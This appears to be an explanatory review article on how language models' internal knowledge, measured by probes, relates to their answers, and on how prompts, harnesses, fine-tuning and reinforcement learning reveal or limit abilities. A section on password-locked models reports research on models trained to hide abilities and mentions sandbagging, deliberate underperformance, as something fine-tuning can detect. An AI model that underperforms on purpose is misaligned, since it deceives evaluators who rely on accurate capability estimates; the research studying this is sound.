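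Four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect as the fitted threshold. They brought the average margin back to zero, left most of the ranking unchanged, and raised accuracy to 81.4%. Letting the model think for up to 2,048 tokens raised accuracy to 90.2%. No threshold on the original scores could have reached that accuracy, so thinking probably improved the ranking itself.

### What the probe found

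A high AUC shows that the activations contain a signal that separates valid conclusions from foils, but that signal may not be logic. Villuri's team therefore measured how well simpler cues separated the two. Word overlap between premises and conclusion gave an AUC of 0.76, but the probe still reached 0.90 on foils made from practically the same words as the true conclusion, where overlap is useless. The probe's AUC was 0.60 or below in the model's first layers and rose to about 0.95 by layer 16, which suggests that the model computed the signal across those layers.

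In another control, the researchers deleted the premises, and a probe still reached an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.96 on the full problems. Without the premises, there is no way to tell whether a conclusion follows, so much of the signal must have come from how plausible the conclusion sounded. When a foil only swapped who did what to whom, the AUC without premises fell to 0.59, while the probe with premises reached 0.92. The model did some of the logic, but the 0.96 overstates how much.

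Probes are harder to interpret when the model writes its own answer. The team asked models to write their own conclusions and tried to predict which were correct. For the 4B model, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete, gave an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for a probe of the activations. Many wrong conclusions were fragments, so a probe could do well just by detecting unfinished answers. If a study probes freely written answers without a baseline of visible features, its results could reflect either this kind of detection or hidden knowledge.

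### Larger models

Villuri's team ran the logic problems on three sizes of Qwen3:

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe (AUC) | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Answer scores (AUC) | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Accuracy, only YES or NO allowed | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, free text | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

As the models grew, the probe's results levelled off by 4B, the answer scores came close to matching them, and forced-choice accuracy kept rising. Free-text accuracy fell between 4B and 8B. The 8B model gave neither YES nor NO in 113 of its 1,200 responses, and it was right in 93.7% of the others. It had therefore become less reliable at following the instruction to answer in one word, not worse at logic. The fitted threshold does no better than the plain forced choice, so the gain over free text at 8B comes from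 reading the scores instead of the text, not from fitting the threshold.

The offset in the smallest model was present before post-training. After pretraining alone, Qwen3-0.6B's average margin was already 2.6 standard deviations too high. The 4B model, also before post-training, had almost no offset and scored 91.4%.

Larger gaps appear in Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*. They trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the gap between the first probe's accuracy and the model's shrank with size but did not close:

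| Model | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 56.5% | 78.7% | 22.2 points |
| Qwen3 14B | 71.6% | 85.8% | 14.2 points |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.5% | 89.1% | 9.6 points |

Park and colleagues conclude that scaling alone is not enough to close the gap. But the gap more than halved as model size increased to 32 billion parameters, the largest they tested. This trend is consistent with the gap either disappearing in much larger models or levelling off.

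The gap also depended on the kind of question. On four of five tests of ordinary knowledge, in subjects such as science and medicine, the probe's score was within a point of the model's for both models tested. The large gaps were on truthfulness and social bias, where a probe may have an advantage that has little to do with knowledge. Park's team trained the probe on questions from the same test, so it could learn what kind of option that test tends to count as correct.

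In one of the bias tests, the correct answer to about half of the questions is that the text doesn't give enough information. Llama 3.1 8B chose this option in only 13–27% of cases, while the probe chose it in 38–51%. The probe had learned from the answer key how often the option is correct, information the model didn't have. The difference therefore looks more like a wrong threshold for choosing this option than like concealed knowledge. Probes trained on one test also often failed to help on another, which suggests that part of what they had learned was specific to the test. Probes can also miss information that the model uses. On a multiple-choice version of the GSM8K word problems, the probe for Qwen3 14B scored 56.6%, while the model itself scored 63.5%.

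### Hidden knowledge of facts

A wrong threshold can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, the study in which some correct answers never appeared in 1,000 attempts, because it compared rankings, which don't use a threshold. Gekhman and colleagues counted knowledge as hidden only if a probe ranked candidate answers better than any score based on the model's output probabilities. They tried the probability of the whole answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model would label the answer "True" when asked to check it. On average, the probe did 40% better than the best of these in relative terms, equivalent to a rise from 0.50 to 0.70. The gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama.

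The researchers compared answers to the same question, so adding the same amount to every answer's score would not change the ranking. But each answer's score can still have its own bias, which a single threshold can't correct. For example, a famous name may get a high probability whether or not it is correct, as "BMW" did for the Volvo bus. These biases may explain why the probe's advantage was much larger here than on the logic problems, where the 8B model's answer scores were within 0.01 of the probe. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because the researchers trained the probe on about 2,000 similar questions but did no such training for the output scores.

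Sampling 1,000 answers and keeping the one the probe scored highest improved accuracy by a relative 12% over choosing the model's most likely token at each step. A further 40% improvement was not possible because the sample did not include the correct answer, which the probe would have ranked first.

### Missed medical hazards

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave 400 short patient cases to Qwen 2.5 7B. Physicians had judged 144 of the cases to be hazards that needed action. A probe separated hazards from benign cases with an AUC of 98.2%, but the model's written responses flagged only 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45.1%. They subtract this rate from the AUC and describe a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does.

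AUC measures how well a system ranks hazards above benign cases, without using a threshold. The 45.1% is sensitivity, the share of hazards flagged at one particular threshold, and it ignores benign cases. A system with an AUC of 98% can have a sensitivity of 45%, or even 0%, if its threshold is high enough, so low sensitivity doesn't show that information was lost. The model's responses can be put on the AUC scale by scoring "flagged" as 1 and "not flagged" as 0. Their AUC is then the average of sensitivity and specificity, the share of benign cases correctly left unflagged. Specificity was 84.4%, so the responses had an AUC of about 65%, which is 33 points below 98%.

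Even that estimate is probably too large, because the researchers used a keyword list to decide whether a response had flagged a hazard, and the list missed phrases such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A refined list raised sensitivity from 45.1% to 72.9%.

Differences in writing style may also have inflated the probe's figure. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazards for the study, whereas 188 of the 256 benign cases were real messages from patients. A rule that labeled every physician-written case a hazard and every real message benign would have an AUC of about 83% without using any information about symptoms. The probe reached at least 95% at every layer, including the earliest, where the logic signal in Qwen3-0.6B was close to chance. This is what one would expect if the probe relied partly on style. Separate results for physician-written cases and real messages would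 show how much style contributed.

Basu's team then tried to correct the missed hazards by changing activations while the model was running, a method known as steering. They did this in Qwen and in Steerling-8B, a model that routes its processing through thousands of labelled concepts. These are the best results for each method:

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
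|---|---|---|
| Changing hazard-related concepts (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Changing random concepts (Steerling-8B) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Fixing the level of 20 hazard-related features (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Pushing towards detected hazards at layer 22 (Qwen) | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Pushing towards detected hazards at layer 23 (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing the relevant concepts worked no better than changing random ones. The last method did best but left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. These counts cover only hazards, so they don't measure how many benign cases the steering turned into false alarms.

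The failures are weaker evidence about hidden knowledge than they seem. The two methods that helped both moved the activations from the average missed hazard towards the average detected one. The probe used a different direction, which separated hazards from benign cases and was only moderately similar to the first. Basu and colleagues suggest using a probe as a separate monitor that sends suspicious cases to a person. This would avoid steering, but it would work only if the probe responds to the hazard itself.

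### Decodable does not mean used

The main objection to all these studies is that a probe is not part of the model. Researchers train the probe on labelled examples to find any combination of the model's thousands of internal values that predicts the label. Its success shows that someone with those labels can extract the information. But the layers that produce the answer were trained differently and may ignore that combination, or the probe may have computed the answer from information that the model never combined. On this view, saying "the model knew the answer but did not give it" attributes an outside observer's knowledge to the model.

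It is tempting to reply that a probe which is right when the model is wrong must have found something that the model threw away. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, show with a small example why this does not follow. Let the correct answer Z be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the model's final state R be a perfect copy of Z. The model computes one score for each answer:

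S = (0, Z − 2).

When Z is 0, the scores are (0, −2). When Z is 1, they are (0, −1). The score for answer 0 is higher both times, so the model always answers 0 and is wrong whenever Z is 1. A probe of the state is right on every one of those errors, but that doesn't show that the scores have lost the answer, because the second score alone is enough to recover Z perfectly. The model loses the information only when it picks the larger score, and adding 1.5 to the second score makes every answer correct.

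In the language of information theory, the uncertainty about Z that remains can only stay the same or grow along the chain:

H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | answer).

In the example, the three values are 0 bits, 0 bits and 1 bit. Comparing a probe with the model's answers measures the total difference between the first and last values. To find out whether the scores have lost information, researchers have to train a second decoder on the scores and compare it with the probe of the state. Villuri and colleagues ran a simple version of this test by comparing answer scores with probes, and found that most of the loss came at the last step.

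Ravulapalli and Chadha ran the test on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with published checkpoints from throughout its training. The prompt paired six names with six words, added some distracting text and asked which word went with one of the names. In one set of trials, a probe at the best layer of the fully trained model picked the right word on 225 of the model's 272 errors. In the separate test of state against scores, which covered 193 errors, the decoder trained on the final state was right 14% of the time and the decoder trained on the scores 18% of the time. Guessing among the six words would be right 17% of the time. Neither decoder learned much from only 20 training examples per word, so the result neither confirms nor rules out a loss between the state and the scores.

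Changing the activations gives better evidence than reading them. When the researchers pushed Pythia's activations towards the probe's choice, the model corrected 174 of 271 errors, compared with 21 for a random push of the same strength. Accuracy over all trials rose from 32% to 75%. The later layers can therefore respond to this direction, but they may rarely rely on it without intervention.

At an early checkpoint in Pythia's training, the same intervention, pushing the model towards the word the probe chose, slightly lowered overall accuracy. It repaired 56 of 298 errors, while pushing towards the correct word, which the researchers supplied, repaired 239. So the model could already respond to a push, but the probe often chose the wrong word.

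Park and colleagues made a similar change on multiple-choice questions. Their method, KAPPA, adjusts the model's activations so that the probe for the model's choice agrees with the probe for the correct answer. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to 73.5%. But the probe for the correct answer is a trained classifier, so the gain could come from what the classifier learned in training rather than from answers the model already had. When Qwen2.5 7B had to write its answers without seeing any options, KAPPA raised its score only from 41.7% to 44.2%.

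### Knowing and acting

Even when a model uses a correct belief, it may not act well, because choosing an action takes a further step. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had open models of 20 to 70 billion parameters play games with hidden information, such as a form of poker. In four of five comparisons, probes estimated the hidden facts, such as an opponent's card or strategy, more accurately than the models did when asked directly. As a control, they trained a similar classifier on the raw information in the prompt. It came close to the probe only on the opponent's strategy, which can be estimated by counting past moves. It stayed near chance on the harder quantities they checked, so the model must have done some of the inference.

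Sobotka and colleagues calculate that playing optimally on the probed beliefs would have improved payoffs in about 95% of games. For this calculation they worked out the best move themselves, a step the models would have to do on their own. When they put the beliefs into the prompt, the models did not consistently earn more, so much of the difficulty seems to lie in turning a belief into a move.

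Agents face a simpler version of this problem when they decide whether to use a tool. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap*, found the same threshold problem in Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. At every size, the models' output scores separated requests that needed a tool from those that did not with an AUC of 0.94–0.98, but their actual choices reflected this separation poorly. A better threshold let them correctly decline to use a tool 87–92% of the time while still calling one on 89–97% of the requests that needed it. Changing the threshold could not fix other agent decisions. For example, the smallest model's scores barely distinguished safe shell commands from unsafe ones (AUC 0.55).

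Whether a tool is needed also depends on the model, since a strong model can do arithmetic without a calculator that a weak one can't. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) had four models try each problem ten times without tools, and counted a tool as necessary for a model if it failed at least once. The models then made the wrong choice about whether to use a tool on 26.5–54.0% of arithmetic problems. Qwen3-8B mostly erred by calling the calculator unnecessarily, while Llama 3.2 3B mostly erred by not calling it when it should have.

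Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether a model needed a tool and another to predict whether the model would call it. At the point where the model chooses its next token, the two probes relied on nearly unrelated directions in the activations. In most of the model's wrong choices, the first probe had correctly predicted whether the tool was needed. Forcing or blocking the tool call according to that probe's prediction cut Qwen3-8B's wrong choices on unseen arithmetic problems from 41.6% to 9.4%.

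It is less clear whether the probe detected the model's awareness of its own limits. Longer sums are harder, and their length is visible in the prompt, so a probe could predict need from length alone. On TruthfulQA, where the wording gives little indication of difficulty, the probe was weaker, and the same repair reduced Qwen3-8B's wrong choices only from 30.5% to 19.9%. A baseline using only the number of digits and operations would show how much of the arithmetic result depends on the model's internal state.

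In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models directly instead of using probes. In one condition, a model listed the tools a task needed without running any. In the other, it could do the task however it chose. On 310 tasks that all required tools, the non-thinking version of Qwen3-235B named the right tools but failed to use them correctly in 43.9% of cases. In 1.3%, it misjudged the need for tools but acted correctly. The difference of 42.6 points measures how far its actions lagged behind its judgement. For the thinking version, the two figures were 4.3% and 2.4%, a difference of only 2.0 points.

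Both versions judged the need for tools correctly about 95–97% of the time, so thinking mainly helped the model act on a judgement it could already make, though the two versions may also differ in their post-training. Other pairs improved less. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap fell from 10.0 to 3.9 points. Thinking does not guarantee a small gap, since DeepSeek-R1 also thinks before acting and had a gap of 44.5 points.

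Thinking did not fix the opposite problem of calling tools unnecessarily. On 398 tasks that needed no tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it didn't need them but used them anyway in 23% of cases without thinking and 42% with thinking.

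## Abilities hidden by prompts, formats and tools

Besides the ability being measured, every test requires a model to follow the instructions, put its answer in the expected form, finish within a length limit and use the tools it has. A mistake in any of these counts as a failure at the task. Elicitation means removing such obstacles, with better prompts, tools or fine-tuning, to find out what the model can do. On coding tasks, switching between good harnesses now usually changes a strong model's score by only a few points. On other tasks the effect is sometimes much larger, and a badly connected tool can hide most of an ability.

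### Small models lose more to the test

Developmental psychologists call these extra requirements task demands and have long argued that they hide abilities in young children. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) asked whether task demands also hide more in small models than in large ones. They tested each ability in a more demanding and a less demanding way, using 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and no post-training.

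Two of the four comparisons were between writing an answer and choosing one. In one puzzle, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The model either had to write the price of the coat ($1.50) or only had to give that price a higher probability than the tempting wrong answer. A second set of problems made the same comparison using patterns of digits. The other two comparisons were between asking the model a question about language and measuring its probabilities directly. For grammar, Hu and Frank either asked the model which of two sentences was more correct or checked which one it gave the higher probability. For word prediction, they either asked which word was likely to come next or read off the probability of the right word.

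For the three abilities scored as right or wrong, they measured the "demand gap" in log odds:

gap = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂)),

where p₁ is accuracy on the less demanding version and p₂ is accuracy on the more demanding one. The gap tended to shrink as models grew, and the trend was statistically significant for every ability except the price puzzles. It also shrank during training. Hu and Frank tested ten checkpoints of one 7-billion-parameter model on digit patterns and word prediction, and both times the less demanding version revealed the ability earlier.

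Guessing could produce part of this pattern. A model that only guesses will be right half the time when choosing between two answers and almost never when writing its own. With accuracies of 50% and 1%, its gap would be 4.6, even though it has no hidden ability. Something like this happened on the price puzzles, where the small models slightly favoured the correct answer over the tempting one but strongly favoured other answers over both. The grammar test avoids this problem because both versions offer two options, but its result was only just significant (p = 0.046). Word prediction also avoids it, and showed a clearer effect (p = 0.005).

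If a demanding prompt or format lowers small models' scores more than large models' scores, the test exaggerates how much ability increases with size. Some abilities that seem to appear at a certain scale may have been present in smaller models that couldn't handle the way the question was asked. Handling the question as asked is still a real improvement for users.

### Large models can lose by writing too much

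Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, found cases that go the other way. Hakim ran 31 models of 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,485 problems from five standard tests of mathematics, science, reading and common sense. On 115 of the problems, or 7.7%, models of up to 10 billion parameters beat those of 70 billion or more, by 28 percentage points on average. Hakim then gave these 115 problems to three small and four large models with three different prompts:

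| Prompt | Small models | Large models | Lead of small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.4% | 40.2% | 44.2 points |
| Brief answer | 81.3% | 66.5% | 14.8 points |
| Final answer only | 69.5% | 61.7% | 7.8 points |

The brief prompt asked for a solution in under 50 words or, on multiple-choice questions, a letter and one sentence. It cut the large models' median response from 197 tokens to 78. With it, the large models went from trailing the smaller ones to leading them by 7.7 points on the mathematics questions and 15.9 points on the harder science questions. Hakim concludes that the large models already had the ability, but elaborating too much made their answers worse.

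Length may not be the main cause, because the brief prompt also changed the format. On multiple-choice questions, the brief prompt asked for a letter but the standard prompt did not, and the scoring software marked a response as wrong if it found no clear choice. On the reading test, where the standard prompt already asked for only "Yes" or "No", the brief prompt did not narrow the gap. The mathematics problems are better evidence for length, because the brief prompt added nothing about format there. But there were only 13 of them, and a 512-token limit may have cut off some long solutions before the final answer.

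The choice of problems also inflates the gain. Hakim picked these 115 problems because large models had failed them under the standard prompt, so almost any new prompt would have fixed some of the failures. By the same reasoning, the small models should have scored lower, but they lost only three points with the brief prompt, so selection is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

Answers that are too long, lack a letter or are cut off all fail to meet the test's demands. Training at larger scale doesn't remove these demands, so using one prompt for all model sizes can understate the abilities of large models as well as small ones. The effect is limited, since large models still did better than small ones on 48% of the 1,485 problems and worse on 7.7%.

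Token limits matter more for agents, which may work for hours. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) recorded the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve each of 289 software and cybersecurity tasks. This minimum was higher for tasks that would take a person longer. If an evaluator gives every task the same token budget, agents will therefore fail some of the longest tasks that they might have solved with a larger one.

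### Elicitation as a procedure

An evaluator who keeps adjusting prompts until the score looks right can reach almost any conclusion. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has published guidelines meant to prevent this. The aim is to estimate what a model could do with a moderate amount of further work, since someone who steals or misuses a model may do that work. The procedure has four steps:

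1. Give the model a fair start: basic fine-tuning for instructions and tool use, room to think, a command line, and some way to manage tasks too long for its context.
2. Run it on a development set and sort the failures by how easy they would be to fix.
3. Improve the prompts, tools or training until every major type of failure has had attention, or until the top five have and new types keep appearing.
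4. Run the result on a separate test set, and correct only the kinds of failure that the rules allow.

METR sorts failures into three types. A spurious failure has an easy fix that would work on nearly any task. Examples include a bug that truncates the instructions, a refusal, and an agent submitting its answer unchecked with most of its budget left. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept or loses track of information from earlier in the task. A tradeoff has a fix that helps on one task but may hurt on another. For example, checking every step reduces mistakes but may use up the agent's tokens.

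The hardest part is deciding whether a failure is spurious or real. METR suggests that an attentive person without special expertise should be able to spot a spurious failure, and that it should recur in the same direction. A model that always underestimates a task's difficulty probably needs only a better prompt, but if it sometimes overestimates it too, the weakness is more likely real.

When a run on the test set fails for a spurious reason, the evaluator may fix the problem and rerun the task, patch the problem and continue the run, or count the run as a success. Real failures still count as failures. The evaluator may treat tradeoffs as either spurious or real failures, depending on what they decided during development. Keeping the test set separate guards against tuning to particular tasks, and a much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests such tuning.

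METR describes the categories as reasoned guesses and had not tested them when it published the guidelines. The resulting score is also an estimate of capability and a poor measure of reliability. METR's rules allow the evaluator to count a success when an agent submits a wrong answer without checking it, but a user would still have the wrong answer.

### What elicitation added to GPT-4

In 2024, METR measured how much OpenAI's post-training had improved GPT-4's performance as an agent. It used 195 tasks, such as repairing a server, building a small web service and answering research questions. With the same simple harness, the pretrained model succeeded on 5% of the tasks and the version that OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30%. METR puts the gain at 26 points (the percentages are rounded). Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best harness produced about the same gain.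 The comparison can't show whether post-training added abilities or only made existing ones usable.

METR then tried to improve on OpenAI's version by rewriting the prompts and adding tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. In the last variant, GPT-4 proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on about 9,000 human ratings, chose among them. With these changes, success rose from 30% to 38%, a difference small enough to be chance. But two ready-made agent programs did noticeably worse than METR's simple harness with the same model, so a poor choice of harness could accidentally hide some of GPT-4's ability.

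Both figures are probably biased. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the pretrained model, so better prompts might have narrowed the 26-point gap. The gain METR achieved itself may be too low, because it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's restricted interface and did not try several obvious techniques.

### What the harness adds now

Harnesses have since become commercial products, and vendors advertise the points they add. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares two of these products with METR's own general-purpose harnesses. It measures the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon than METR's harness in 50.7% of samples, and Codex with GPT-5 did in 14.5%. Neither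 difference was statistically significant, and giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

The products may be at a disadvantage in such tests because their makers designed them to work with a person present. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, sometimes finished by offering further help to a user who did not exist. METR read transcripts of runs in which the products did unusually badly and found that the scoring software had rejected some correct answers because of a stray space or line break, so it rescored those runs.

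Comparisons like this need a control, since the same model in the same harness gets different results on different runs. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, supplied one. They ran seven models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, and then repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did a plain rerun. Four of the models also attempted a larger set of 445 easier tasks. The table compares the best and worst harness for each model, using the average where there was more than one run:

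| Model | Best harness | Worst harness | Gap | Largest change on a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | mini-SWE-agent, 70.9% | OpenCode, 66.6% | 4.3 points | 1.2 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | mini-SWE-agent, 79.3% | OpenCode, 70.1% | 9.2 points | no rerun |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | OpenCode, 83.6% | mini-SWE-agent, 81.8% | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (on 391 tasks) | Claude Code, 95.1% | mini-SWE-agent, 93.1% | 2.0 points | no rerun |

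Liu and Han could show that eight of the twelve differences between pairs of harnesses were within 5 points. The clearest exception was Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode because the output limit cut off some of its responses and the model could not continue them there. OpenCode was not worse in general. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hardest tasks, so a developer can't assume that a harness comparison made with one model holds for another. Cost varied more than accuracy, by a factor of three to four for one model.

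*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports similar results for three open models in three harnesses. The harness explained 0.3% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the model 2.7% and the task 32%. Single pass-or-fail results vary so much that even a small share of the variance can reflect a noticeable difference in success rates. If about half of all attempts succeed, 0.3% means that a harness's success rate typically differs from the average by roughly 3 points. *Harness-Bench* (2026) reports gaps of 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine models, but these are gaps between the best and worst of seven harnesses, which are naturally larger than the gap between a typical pair.

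Much larger gaps appear when a harness is poorly suited to the task. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 68% of a set of software repairs in a specialised harness and 34% in a general one. How the harness is connected to the benchmark can matter even more. Liu and Han cite a case in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one. The gap reflects spurious failures in METR's sense, and a reader who saw only the first score would badly underestimate the model.

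Outside coding, the harness's effect varies. *BankerToolBench* (2026) found that the harness had only a modest effect on the quality of investment-banking work but a large effect on running time. In *SpatialBench* (2025), which tests the analysis of biological data, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38.4% in a basic harness, 48.1% in Claude Code and 61.7% in a specialist harness. The gains came mainly on tasks with many steps and intermediate programming.

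Published coding scores suggest that stronger models need less help from the harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists results from 23.2% to 38.8% for GPT-4o, depending on the harness, and from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. But these scores come from different sources, and the Claude range mixes two models.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested the idea and registered the prediction in advance. Five models answered questions that required browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, each in three harnesses. The prediction failed. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst harness was 6 points for GPT-5.5 but 14 for Claude Opus 4.7, and Opus's gap rose to 28 when Starace excluded runs affected by a software defect. The harness that did worst with Opus had a web browser instead of the search tool used in the other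 two, so the structure of the harness may not be responsible for the gap. Starace also ran every model with thinking switched off, which is not how most people would use them on such questions.

### Fine-tuning as a stronger test

When prompts and tools fail to bring out an ability, the model may lack it, or nobody may have found the right prompt. Fine-tuning can settle some of these cases because it changes the model itself. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models with known hidden abilities to test how far evaluators can trust fine-tuning.

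The researchers trained each model on examples that showed a strong answer if the prompt contained a password and a much weaker model's answer if it didn't. For programming, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to imitate the poor code of one with 1 billion unless the prompt contained the password. The researchers then fine-tuned the locked model on good solutions, without the password, and measured how much of the hidden ability returned.

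On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, training on a single worked solution often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 solutions were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. Training on one subject usually unlocked others as well, even when each had its own password. One example can't teach a model to program, so the training must have released an ability the model already had, as with the 13-parameter update that raised Qwen's mathematics score.

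Fine-tuning failed, or worked only partly, in several conditions:

- The demonstrations were poor. Training on a weaker model's answers lifted the locked model above that weaker model, but often left it far below its performance with the password, however many examples it saw.
- The demonstrations came from a subject that the researchers had never locked. These did little to unlock the others.
- The model had no demonstrations and started too low. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the ability in programming, where some attempts succeeded. It did worse in mathematics, because the locked model so rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

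Poor demonstrations are a particular concern for advanced models. Testers can't write the good examples that made the method work so well here if a model's hidden ability exceeds their own.

Hidden abilities in ordinary models may also be harder to bring out. Greenblatt and colleagues trained the strong behaviour into their models before or while hiding it, which probably made it easier to recover. In a toy experiment, small models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock. So if a few examples fail to bring out an ability, that is only weak evidence that the model lacks it. Models may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Fine-tuning is one way to look for it.

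### What published claims leave out

A reader can judge a claim that AI fails at some task only by knowing which model the researchers tested and how. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, checked how often papers provide this. They used a language model to extract details from 18,574 papers, most of them published between 2022 and April 2026, that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming. They could also obtain the full text of about a quarter of the papers. The shares below cover only papers to which each item applied:

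| What the paper states | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Whether thinking was on or off, in the abstract | 2.2% |
| Whether thinking was on or off, in the full text | 21.2% |
| Whether the model had tools, in the full text | 5.6% |
| When the test took place, in the full text | 18.4% |
| Every applicable setting, in the full text | 1.2% |

Many papers do not identify the model they tested. In their audit, Gringras and Salahshoor classed 995 papers from 2025 and early 2026 as testing nothing stronger than GPT-3.5, a model from 2022 and 2023. Only 207 of these papers named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the others wrote only "ChatGPT", which Gringras and Salahshoor counted as GPT-3.5. Yet an estimated 52.5% of all abstracts drew conclusions about AI or language models in general.

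The models tested in the audited papers were usually behind the best ones available at the time. The median shortfall was about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 on an index that combines many benchmarks. Most papers gave no test date, so this figure relies on the audit's guess that testing took place 180 days before publication. Among papers that gave a date, the shortfall was a third as large.

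Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any tests, so none of this shows that the claims are wrong. They had expected papers with negative conclusions to use more outdated models than papers with positive ones, but found no such difference. The missing settings are also a problem for claims of success, but they matter most for claims of inability, which a better prompt, a larger budget or an added tool could overturn.

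## Whether post-training adds ability or makes it dependable

Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers can train a model to usually solve problems it once solved only rarely. Researchers disagree about whether it also lets the model solve problems it couldn't solve before. If it doesn't, pretraining sets the limit on what a model can do, and this kind of post-training only makes the model more dependable within that limit.

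### Learning from checked answers

A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), repeats four steps:

1. Sample a group of answers to one problem, often eight.
2. Score each answer 1 if it passes an automatic check, such as a known solution or a test suite, and 0 if it fails.
3. Compare each score r with the rest of the group by computing A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.
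4. Adjust the model's parameters to make answers with a positive A more probable and answers with a negative A less probable.

Suppose two of the eight answers are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so A is 1.73 for the right answers and −0.58 for the wrong ones. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the mean and A is zero for all of them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model then learns nothing from the problem. When a model solves a problem 2% of the time, 85% of its groups of eight contain no right answer.

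A made-up test with two problems shows what this can do to pass@k (at least one success in k attempts). The model starts with a 20% chance of solving problem A on one attempt and a 2% chance of solving problem B:

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After training, B unaffected | 90% | 2% | 46% | 99.7% |
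| After training, B crowded out | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 61% |

The last row is possible because the same parameters produce both answers. Strengthening the approach that works on A can make the unusual approach that B needs rarer. Measuring single attempts would show a fourfold improvement in both cases.

### When the untrained model catches up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues looked for this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B before and after reinforcement learning. They used six mathematics tests, ranging from GSM8K's word problems to AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students. They also tested other models on programming and on problems with images.

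The trained models did better with one or a few attempts per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models, meaning the same models before reinforcement learning, overtook them. On the Minerva math test, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

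The longer a model is trained, the more the range of problems it can solve seems to narrow. In a separate run on 2,000 problems, 150 steps of GRPO raised pass@1 on new problems from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%. Another 300 steps raised pass@1 only to 28.3% and cut pass@256 to 63.9%. Over those same 300 steps, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, so the model was mostly getting better at problems it had already practised. Yue and colleagues also compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, and three of them left pass@256 on new problems slightly above the base model's. After moderate training, pass@256 is therefore better described as unchanged than as lower.

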